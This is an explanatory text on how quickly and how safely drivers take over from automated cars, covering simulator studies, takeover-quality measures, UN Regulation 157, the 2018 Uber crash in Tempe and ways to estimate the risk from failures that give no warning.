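Zhang and colleagues take this distinction from earlier research on braking. When there is no hurry, drivers may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before they take over, which is sensible but lengthens the measured response time.

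Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) deals with these unhurried takeovers. In their own experiment, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. Popular Science covered the study under the headline *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars*, but the long times don't show this, because someone who takes 20 seconds when there is no hazard may be able to take over in three in an emergency.

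The experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed also show longer responses with longer time budgets. Zhang and colleagues give the averages for the four most common budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Choice is probably not the only cause of this pattern. A driver who would have needed four seconds crashes when the time budget is three, and is then usually left out of the average. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds, regardless of the time budget. With three seconds available, about a third of drivers would be too late, and the rest would average 2.0 seconds. With seven seconds, the average would be 2.6. Leaving out the late drivers would alone create a difference of 0.6 or 0.7 seconds, about a third of the 1.9-second difference in the table.

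Eye tracking can help explain why a driver responded slowly. Two drivers might both take the wheel ten seconds after an alert. If one looks at the road after one second and checks the mirrors before taking over, much of the delay was probably a choice. If the other keeps reading for nine seconds, the alert may have failed to get their attention, and an urgent takeover might have ended in a crash.

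Researchers can estimate how much of a driver's reaction time is chosen by giving the same people a calm takeover and an urgent one, with the same alert, secondary task and endpoint. Half should have the calm takeover first, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. If a driver takes 8 seconds in the calm takeover and 2.5 in the urgent one, about 5.5 seconds of the calm response were probably optional.

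An engineer setting a minimum time budget should use the times that the slowest drivers need in an urgent takeover, plus time to complete the manoeuvre. The 25.7-second response doesn't mean that every car must give 26 seconds' notice. A fast average in an urgent test doesn't show that drivers will respond quickly on the road, where they first have to realise that the situation is urgent. Whether a faster response is safer depends on what the driver does with the controls.

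## Judging whether the driver took over safely

A driver can take over quickly and still cause a crash, for example by braking hard with a lorry close behind or swerving into an occupied lane. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested whether drivers with less time respond faster but worse.

### Five seconds or seven

The 32 participants, all BMW employees, sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it asked them to take over. They did a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes on average, a tone and an icon requested a takeover. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash in the participant's lane, five seconds away for half the participants and seven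 for the rest. They could avoid it by stopping or moving into the next lane. A second group drove the same route manually, without an alert.

Gold and colleagues excluded four participants whom the crash had already distracted from the task. The average times to the first input for the two automated groups come from the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues.

| Group | Drivers | First input | Time left after it | Average peak acceleration |
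|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 s | 15 | 2.10 s | 2.90 s | 6.81 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 s | 13 | 2.89 s | 4.11 s | 5.67 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 s | 5 | 1.23 s (4 drivers) | 3.77 s | 2.89 m/s² |
| Manual, 7 s | 8 | – | – | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers responded faster when they had less time. When they had five seconds, they first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds, compared with 3.10 and 3.65 seconds when they had seven. Three of the 15 drivers who had five seconds stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers also braked more often when they had less time, which the researchers interpret as a way to gain time when a driver hasn't yet decided what to do.

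They conclude that the faster responses were generally worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.419). Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.7 m/s² lower to 4.0 m/s² higher in the five-second group. Three poor manoeuvres among 15 drivers are too few to confirm the conclusion or rule it out.

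The comparison with manual driving is more convincing. Drivers who had been using the automation reached two to three times the peak acceleration of manual drivers, and both differences were significant. Even with seven seconds, they accelerated about twice as hard as the manual drivers who had five, although they had slightly more time left after their first input. The two extra seconds did not make up for the manual drivers already knowing what the traffic around them was doing.

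Within a fixed time budget, a faster response leaves the driver more time for the manoeuvre, and drivers in the TU Delft experiment did best when they had more time left. But a short average takeover time is a warning sign when it results from a short time budget.

### What each quality measure misses

Researchers use dozens of measures of takeover quality. Six of them cover most of what a safety test needs:

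| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | The lowest value of distance ÷ closing speed between the request and the end of the manoeuvre | Braking that endangers the vehicle behind |
| Peak acceleration | The highest value of √(lengthwise² + sideways²) after the request | A driver who does nothing and hits the obstacle |
| Lane drift | The car's greatest distance from the lane centre, or the standard deviation of its position | Whether the driver meant to leave the lane |
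| Mirror checks | Whether the driver looked in the mirror and over the shoulder before changing lanes | Whether the driver noticed what was there |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Whether the driver braked, steered, did both or did neither | How well the driver carried it out |
| Collision | Contact with another vehicle, person or object | Near misses |

Cao and colleagues found minimum time to collision in 17 of the 71 papers they reviewed, but the measure can rank drivers in the wrong order. Suppose two drivers at 120 km/h are 7 seconds from a stationary wreck, and both respond after 2 seconds. The first brakes at 8 m/s² and stops about 97 metres short of the wreck. The time to collision never falls below 5 seconds, but a lorry behind might not stop in time. The second changes lanes smoothly over 3 seconds, with a peak sideways acceleration of about 2.4 m/s². The time to collision falls to 2 seconds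 before the car leaves the lane. The second driver scores worse but, if the next lane is empty, has probably taken over more safely. Liang and colleagues cite a similar objection, that drivers often achieve a long minimum time to collision by braking abruptly.

Peak acceleration would separate these two drivers. It also has a physical meaning, because a car becomes unstable as it approaches the limit of its tyres' grip, which is about 10 m/s² on a dry road. But a driver who never touches the controls has a peak acceleration of almost zero until the impact, so the measure is useful only alongside a count of collisions.

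Lane drift is a suitable measure when drivers should stay in their lane, as in the San José State study, where most drivers who left their lane didn't know it. If drivers have to steer around something, the standard deviation of lane position mostly reflects the lane change they were supposed to make. Nineteen papers in Cao and colleagues' review still used it, more than any other quality measure. When there is nothing to hit, some researchers use the time until the car would cross the lane marking.

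Recording whether drivers check their mirrors and look over their shoulder can reveal a danger that the other measures don't. Gold and colleagues left the middle lane empty, so drivers who changed lanes without looking didn't hit anyone. Many drivers used the side mirror and the indicator, but only a minority in either automated group looked over their shoulder. A vehicle in the blind spot could have turned some apparently successful takeovers into collisions. Researchers can test this by putting a vehicle there for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

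The best manoeuvre depends on the situation. Braking to a halt is sensible if both neighbouring lanes are full, but dangerous if a neighbouring lane is free and another vehicle is close behind. Researchers should therefore decide before the test which manoeuvres count as acceptable.

Collisions are the easiest outcome to interpret, but they may well not occur in a small test. The speed at impact is also worth reporting, because hitting a wreck at 20 km/h is much less severe than hitting it at 120 km/h.

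### Reporting time and quality together

Separate averages for time and quality don't show whether the same drivers did well on both. A count of drivers by outcome does. In an invented comparison of two alerts, with 100 drivers each:

| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Median takeover time | 1.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Took over in time, with good control | 70 | 84 |
| Took over in time, with poor control | 22 | 10 |
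| Collided or never responded | 8 | 6 |

Takeover time is half a second shorter with alert A. But responsiveness, the share of drivers who respond both in time and adequately, is 70% with alert A and 84% with alert B. The 95% interval for that difference is about 2.5 to 25.5 percentage points, so alert B is probably better.

"Good control" needs a written definition. For example, a takeover could count as good if it happens without a collision, peak acceleration stays below 5 m/s², and the driver checks the mirror before any lane change. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, so a careful report also gives the counts under a stricter and a looser rule. A chart that plots each driver's takeover time against peak acceleration lets readers apply their own limits.

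Liang and colleagues recommend a composite score that combines measures of the car's movement with the driver's comfort and workload. A single score makes designs easier to compare, but its weights can hide failures. If comfort counts for half of the score, an alert that most drivers find pleasant could score higher than one that prevents more crashes. Collisions and missing responses should therefore stay outside the score.

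### The safety margin and the slow driver

The time a driver has left for the manoeuvre is the safety margin:

- Safety margin = time budget − takeover time

A positive margin doesn't necessarily leave enough room to stop. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the average driver had a margin of 2.90 seconds with the shorter time budget and 4.11 seconds with the longer one. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 97 and 137 metres in those times. Stopping within those distances would require braking at about 5.7 and 4.1 m/s², respectively. A driver with a five-second budget who took 3.5 seconds to respond would have only 50 metres left and would need to brake at 11 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver. That driver would have to steer to avoid a collision, even if the next lane was occupied.

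A time budget that suits the average driver therefore will not suit many others. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review's argument that designing for the average driver leaves out a large part of the driving population.

The size of that part can be estimated from a published average and standard deviation. The young drivers in heavy traffic whom Liang and colleagues tabulate averaged 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17. If their times follow a lognormal distribution:

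- σ = √ln(1 + (1.17 ÷ 3.52)²) = 0.324
- μ = ln(3.52) − σ² ÷ 2 = 1.206
- Share of drivers slower than t seconds = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) ÷ σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At five seconds, the value in the brackets is 1.25, so about 11% of drivers take longer than five seconds. At seven seconds, it is 2.29, and about 1% take longer than seven seconds.

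| Driver | Takeover time | Margin with a 7 s time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Slower than 95% of drivers | 5.7 s | 1.3 s |
| Slower than 99% of drivers | 7.1 s | None |

A seven-second time budget is twice the average takeover time, but if the manoeuvre takes three seconds, drivers have four seconds to respond, and about 29% would not respond in time. Covering 99% of drivers would take about ten seconds, with 7.1 to respond and 3 for the manoeuvre.

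The real share of drivers who take longer than seven seconds may well be higher than 1%. An average and a standard deviation don't determine the shape of a distribution, and by Cantelli's inequality, the experiment's figures are compatible with a share as high as 10%. The participants also had nothing else to do and were expecting something to happen. On the road, some drivers will be asleep, wearing headphones or turned towards a child in the back seat. If 3% of drivers fail to respond within seven seconds for such reasons and the rest behave as in the experiment, the share who are too late rises from about 1% to about 4%.

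### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need and then add a buffer. The prediction could draw on the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, a personal profile or heart rate. The review rates steering and pedal sensors as widely validated and heart-rate trackers as emerging. It describes gaze as consistently validated in one place but rates it as emerging in another.

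Liang and colleagues took ten studies that had recommended a time budget and subtracted the takeover time from each recommendation. The remaining buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, so the buffer would be the larger part of the time budget.

That figure reflects the time budgets the experiments tested more than what drivers need. Eight of the ten studies recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or the only one, so a longer one might have done better. One of them recommended 15 seconds, and without it the average buffer falls to 5.3 seconds. The review also cites an experiment that compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a preset rate. This is better evidence, because the researchers varied the buffer and judged it by a safety outcome.

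The proposal also assumes an inverted-U relation between the time budget and the outcome. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. As the time budget grows, the outcome improves up to a peak, then slowly gets worse because the wait is inefficient and uncomfortable and drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

The rising half of the curve has reasonable support. Most experiments that compared several time budgets recommended a longer one over the shortest, and braking-distance calculations also favor more time. There is much less evidence for the falling half. One study tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable. Liang and colleagues cite it as showing that safety stops improving noticeably with more time, which would mean the curve flattens rather than falls. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, which is hard to reconcile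 with an early peak, at least for them.

Liang and colleagues present the curve as a qualitative proposal that still needs testing. They expect safety to remain high after the peak, so the decline would be mostly in comfort and efficiency. An engineer choosing between a time budget that may be too short and one that may be too long should therefore choose the longer one. An experiment that gave people time budgets of 10, 20 and 40 seconds over several weeks could separately test whether very early requests lead drivers to ignore them.

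Prediction has a further problem. If the car predicts three seconds and the driver takes six, half of a six-second buffer is gone before the manoeuvre begins. The car should therefore plan for a slow response from a driver in that state, not the expected one:

- Adaptive time budget = takeover time that 99% of such drivers would beat + time for the manoeuvre

Nor can the car always give the time it calculates, because its sensors detect some hazards too late.

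### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rules for Level 3 cars use a fixed minimum instead. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not the United States or China.

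The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what follows:

| Time after the request starts | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound, a vibration or both, and suspends any video or game on its own displays |
| Until the driver takes over or the fallback starts | Keeps driving, and may slow down but not stop unless the situation requires it |
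| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel unless the car is stationary |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the fallback, called a "minimum risk manoeuvre", if the driver hasn't responded |

During the fallback the car switches on its hazard lights and comes to a standstill, and it is designed to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes, or its own lane if it can't. The driver can still take over at any point. Afterwards the automation stays off until the driver next starts the car.

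When the need for a takeover is known in advance, as at the car's motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. Ten seconds at a constant 130 km/h followed by nine seconds of braking at 4 m/s² cover about 520 metres. For roadworks, bad weather or a fault, the car must request a takeover as soon as the system detects the problem.

The ten seconds therefore differ from the time budget in most experiments. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, which is only about four seconds away at that speed, so it can't give ten seconds' notice of a stationary lorry first detected at that range. The regulation requires the car to keep driving safely after the request and to brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. In Gold and colleagues' simulator the participant had to avoid the wreck,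 whereas an approved car should avoid it whether or not the driver responds, so crash rates from such experiments shouldn't be used to predict crash rates for these cars.

Severe failures are the exception. If an essential control unit fails or the car loses its brakes, the fallback may begin immediately and the car may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements, so a driver's quick response could matter a great deal.

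The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the past 30 seconds. When it finds too few signs, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. If a driver fell asleep just after a successful check, about 55 seconds could pass before the earliest fallback (30 + 15 + 10). At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in that time.

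Braking without holding the steering wheel doesn't switch the automation off in these cars, so a driver's first deliberate input can come before automated driving ends. The regulation also requires a data recorder, but its time stamps need to be accurate only to within one second. The recorded interval between a request and the driver's takeover could therefore be wrong by up to two seconds, which is most of a typical takeover time, so researchers measuring takeovers need a more precise log.

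The regulation's handover provisions require signs of attention. For instance, a driver who takes hold of the wheel after a request must also be looking at the road or the mirrors, or have their head turned towards the driving task, before the automation switches off. The provisions set no limit on how hard the driver may then brake or how far the car may drift.

The regulation first took effect in January 2021, and the current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the top speed from 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), Supplement 4 deals with restarting the system and with lane changes, a proposed Supplement 5 would exempt systems approved under a new UN regulation on automated driving, and a draft Supplement 7, due for a vote in March 2027, covers cooperation between approval authorities. None of the three concerns the timing of takeovers, but a manufacturer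 should still check the full set of supplements before relying on any single paragraph.

### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

Private buyers have almost no Level 3 cars to choose from. In 2025, only Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda had production models, all with limited availability, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts*. BMW then dropped its system from the 7 Series with the facelift planned for April 2026. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, the option cost 6,000 euros and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Mercedes-Benz had already pulled back from Level 3 with its revised S-Class.

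Mercedes-Benz and BMW now concentrate on systems that the driver has to supervise, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Mercedes-Benz plans to introduce hands-free motorway driving in Germany at the end of 2026, at up to 130 km/h, and says that drivers must always be ready to take over (Ashby, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, 2026). The system will work at higher speeds than BMW's Level 3 system did, but drivers will not be allowed to look away from the road.

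China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. The fleet of one of them, the Arcfox Alpha S, had driven more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Individuals apparently can't buy either model yet. Designated operators run both on specified roads, and the public can try them only by hailing a ride, according to *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026), an automatically generated news summary. Takeover times from these fleets would describe the operators' drivers, who may be more practised than owners.

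More Level 3 cars are due soon. Changan, which makes the other approved Chinese car, expects to begin mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). Volkswagen is testing in the Chinese city of Hefei under a permit reported in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026), and aims to deliver cars the same year. General Motors' first will be the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Until such cars reach ordinary owners in large numbers, simulator experiments will remain the main evidence of how well those owners take over.

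## Estimating the risk from failures that give no warning

Most of the experiments described so far begin with an alert, so they don't measure the time a driver needs to notice a silent failure. The dashboard may not help the driver notice, because *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) describes failures in which the display still shows the system as active.

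### The Tempe crash

One drive in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 included both an announced takeover and a failure that gave no warning. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the drive in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

An Uber test car crashed at night on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route, with one operator on board. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

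Later, a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Signal to the operator | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | None | Looked down towards the phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | None | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassified her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | None | Kept looking down |
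| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object | None | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | None | Kept looking down |
| About 1 | Continued to hold back braking | None | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 | Began a gradual slowdown | Sound | Kept looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | – | Began to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

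The system reported no fault during the trip. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. During that second, the design relied on the operator to see the danger without an alert.

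The operator's takeover time was 0.18 seconds when measured from the alert, shorter than the shortest average in Zhang and colleagues' pooled experiments. The operator was probably responding to the sight of the woman rather than to the alert. An attentive driver would have had her in view from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend. Measured from that moment, the response took almost 3.9 seconds.

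The NTSB also found that the operator looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. The operator glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes, seven times for at least three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

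### Drivers who look but don't act

Watching the road is not always enough. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid.

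Victor and colleagues had explained the system's limits to some drivers, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers attribute these crashes to a mismatch of expectations, in which drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

With only 76 drivers, the true share could be from about 18% to 39%. The 28% figure also includes collisions with the bag, which some drivers may not have thought worth avoiding, so it may overstate how many would hit another car.

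### Drivers who expect a failure

Drivers do much better when failures are frequent and catching them is their only task. For *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) gave 20 people 192 simulator trials each. In every 15-second trial, the automation made a small or large steering error in a bend, and the participant took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The car left the road in nine trials, or 0.25%.

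The researchers described each failure by the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. Without a secondary task, the average results fit a straight line:

- Time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available when the failure began (all in seconds)

Response time is the time available minus the time left when the driver responds. Drivers with 2.2 seconds available responded after about 1.1 seconds, while those with 7.1 seconds took about 4.2. A small steering error takes longer to notice, so the response time to a silent failure depends heavily on the failure.

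In half of the trials, participants also had to listen for target letters. This cut the time left at takeover by about 0.1 seconds and made it roughly 10% more variable. This small effect matters in the slowest responses. For a failure that leaves two seconds, Mole and colleagues predict that drivers would respond too late 1.3% of the time without the task and 4.4% with it.

They regard these predictions as a lower limit, because the participants faced no traffic, had few visual distractions and knew that failures were coming. To show the effect of surprise, they added one second to the response time, about the difference that Zhang and colleagues found between a first and a second takeover. The predicted share of late responses then rose above 75% for a car that stops turning in a typical bend on a British rural road or motorway. An experiment with well-prepared drivers can therefore underestimate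 the risk many times over.

Differences between trials by the same person accounted for about 61% of the predicted variation, compared with 35% for differences between people. Selecting test drivers with fast average times would therefore leave most of the variation in place.

Drivers missed takeovers more often when hazards were harder to see. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through a practice failure and then six silent failures, about one every five minutes, in a moving simulator. The hazards included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and a car pulling into the lane. Drivers did not take over in 32 (15%) of the 218 events analysed. The odds of a takeover were about 15 times lower at night than by day (95% interval about 6 to 40), and about nine times lower when something hid the hazard at first.

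Some of these drivers had a head-up display that showed outlines around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both. A missing outline around a pedestrian could have revealed the failure. Wang, He and colleagues found that the outlines alone made drivers feel more aware of the situation, and they suggest that this awareness helps drivers take over. But the displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, and those that showed the planned path increased trust. A display that increases trust in a failing car could do harm, so it needs a larger test that counts missed takeovers.

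Hand position also affects the response. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) staged a silent failure in a Level 2 car. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after an average of 3.7 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car drifted out of its lane. Having hands on the wheel may help a driver feel a steering error, but it did not prevent crashes in the Volvo experiments, where drivers had to understand what they were seeing.

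Comparisons with manual driving support the same conclusion. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers made their first manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when supervising the automation than when driving manually.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 drivers had to correct a car that steered towards a motorcyclist in every automated drive. The drives were only 1.4 km long, and the researchers had warned the drivers to expect such errors, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an unsuspecting driver would miss the failure. They are useful for designing the steering, because drivers felt less in control when the automation resisted them.

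### Combining the failure rate with the driver's response

The risk from silent failures depends on how often they happen and how often the driver fails to deal with them:

- Unhandled failures per mile = failures needing a response per mile × chance of an inadequate response

An inadequate response may be too late, unsafe or absent. An unhandled failure does not always cause a crash, because a pedestrian may jump back or the next lane may be empty. The expected number of crashes is therefore the number of unhandled failures multiplied by the chance that such a failure ends in a crash.

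| Failures needing a response | Inadequate responses | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 10% | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 28% | 1 per 36,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 50% | 1 per 200,000 miles |

The first two rows show the same risk, although the second system fails a tenth as often. The third row uses the share of drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track. If drivers crashed at that rate, the second system would be nearly three times as dangerous as the first.

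Making a system more reliable reduces the risk only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the share of inadequate driver responses grows. If that share starts at 1%, it can grow at most a hundredfold, so a system that fails more than a hundred times less often must be safer. With smaller improvements, the result depends on how much worse drivers respond.

A takeover log can't show what share of failures drivers miss, because it records only the failures they caught. Suppose a company's fleet logs one necessary takeover every 1,000 miles. If its drivers miss 1% of failures, one failure goes unhandled every 99,000 miles, and if they miss 10%, one goes unhandled every 9,000 miles. The log looks the same in both cases, so the company has to measure the share of missed failures separately.

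### Rare failures and watchfulness

The idea that people watch a reliable machine less carefully is older than automated cars. The NTSB cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring on automation complacency, which means watching a system too little because it usually works. It also cites a 1982 book for the finding that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

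The silent-failure experiments fit this pattern:

| Experiment | How often the automation failed | Inadequate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | In every 15-second trial | 0.25% left the road |
| Wang, He and colleagues | About every five minutes | 15% did not take over |
| Victor and colleagues | Once, after 30 minutes | 28% hit the object |

But correcting a car's steering at 18 mph on an empty road is easier than noticing a hidden pedestrian, so the pattern could be due to the difficulty of the task rather than the rarity of the failures. A direct test would randomly assign people to different failure rates and then give everyone the same silent failure at the end. Detecting a rise in inadequate responses from 10% to 28% would take about 74 people in each group.

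Owners of Level 2 cars also report lapses. One of the Tesla users Nordhoff interviewed admitted to "just not paying attention" when the car was new. Another sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. Cooper and colleagues found that system warnings increased over six to eight weeks, which also suggests that drivers become less careful with use.

Drivers may not notice when their attention drops. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator study in which people using automation overestimated how aware they were and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to check whether drivers are still watching.

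Crash reports show that the danger is real, but they are weaker evidence because they leave out drivers who noticed a similar failure in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* examines two real crashes in which the driver relied too much on a Level 2 system that gave no warning. In one, the car ran into an engineering vehicle at roadworks on a well-lit urban expressway.

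Other findings don't fit a simple decline in watchfulness. Reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road for half an hour, and most of them avoided the object. On California roads, test drivers' response times rose only slightly as their companies accumulated miles. The commentary *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that people would have to be superhuman to respond instantly to rare errors. That is too strong a claim about every driver, but even a small share of missed failures matters across a large fleet.

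The Tempe operator seems to have chosen to look away rather than gradually lost concentration. The operator put the phone in place before setting off, and the 26.5-second glance came on the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash. The NTSB calls the distraction a typical effect of complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, or about 800 miles, and long experience of a car that usually drove without problems may have made watching a show seem safe. But a driver who decides to watch a show needs a different remedy from one who is trying to concentrate and failing.

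### Why the two factors aren't independent

A company might estimate next year's risk by multiplying this year's share of inadequate responses by next year's lower failure rate. That assumes drivers will respond as well to the improved system. But as failures become rarer, drivers will have less practice and may also relax. If their responses get worse as a result, the calculation will underestimate the risk.

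The two factors can be linked at a single moment too, because darkness or a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both the sensors and the driver. For example, suppose a fleet drives half of its miles by day and half at night:

| | Failures per 10,000 miles | Inadequate responses | Unhandled failures per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Night | 9 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Simple average | 5 | 10% | 0.82 |

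Multiplying the average failure rate by the average share of inadequate responses gives 0.5 unhandled failures per 10,000 miles, or one every 20,000 miles. The correct figure is 0.82, or about one every 12,000 miles. The company should therefore multiply the rate by the share separately for each condition and type of failure, then combine the results in proportion to the miles driven.

### Driver monitoring

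Cameras can detect when a driver looks away. Uber had one pointing at the operator in Tempe, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. According to the NTSB, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it usually checked only after someone reported a problem.

After the crash in Tempe, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The system might not have saved the woman who was killed if it had acted only on the operator's last glance away from the road. That glance began about six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have left the operator three seconds to respond.

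The NTSB calculated that full braking had to start about two seconds before impact for the car to stop in time. This seems cautious, since a car braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph stops in about 21 metres, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. The operator would therefore have had between one and two seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake. The same operator had taken three seconds to respond to the announced disengagement earlier in the trip.

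The system would probably have helped more earlier. A chime during the driver's first long glance away from the road, followed by a call from a supervisor, could have got the driver to stop watching the television show long before the woman stepped into the road.

Gaze monitoring helps when drivers look away, but it does little for those who look at a hazard and expect the car to avoid it, like the 21 who crashed on Volvo's track. Sensors that measure force on the steering wheel are even less effective, because they don't detect where the driver is looking. They can also cause accidental disengagements, which one of Nordhoff's interviewees found hard to avoid when trying to show that their hands were on the wheel.

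### Planned test events

A company can also stage occasional failures without telling drivers when to expect them. Drivers then experience failures more often than the system alone would produce, which should help them remember that one can happen. The evidence for this is indirect. People respond faster in their second takeover than in their first, and the simulator participants who faced constant failures rarely left the road.

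Training operators before they start the job may not have the same effect. Uber's operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed in front of the car, including away from crosswalks, but this did not prevent the crash in Tempe.

Staged failures also measure how often drivers respond inadequately, which a takeover log leaves out. If drivers miss 3 of 300 staged failures, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. The estimate is useful only if the staged failures are as hard to notice as real ones and drivers can't recognise them as tests. As in other forced-takeover tests, dangerous failures should be staged on a closed track or in a simulator.

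### Shorter shifts

At the time of the crash, Uber allowed operators to drive for up to 10 hours and required a break after 4.5. It later cut time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The shorter limits are sensible protection against fatigue, but they would not have changed the outcome in Tempe, where the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The Volvo drivers crashed after half an hour of automation. A two-hour limit therefore does not remove the need to check whether people are watching in the first hour.

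### A second operator

Uber used two people in each car until the autumn of 2017. One sat ready to take over while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car. Uber went back to two after the crash.

The NTSB thought a second operator would both help watch the road and remind the first of their duties. In Tempe, the reminder might have mattered more, since few people would watch television at the wheel with a colleague beside them. The NTSB did not compare crash rates with one and two operators, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

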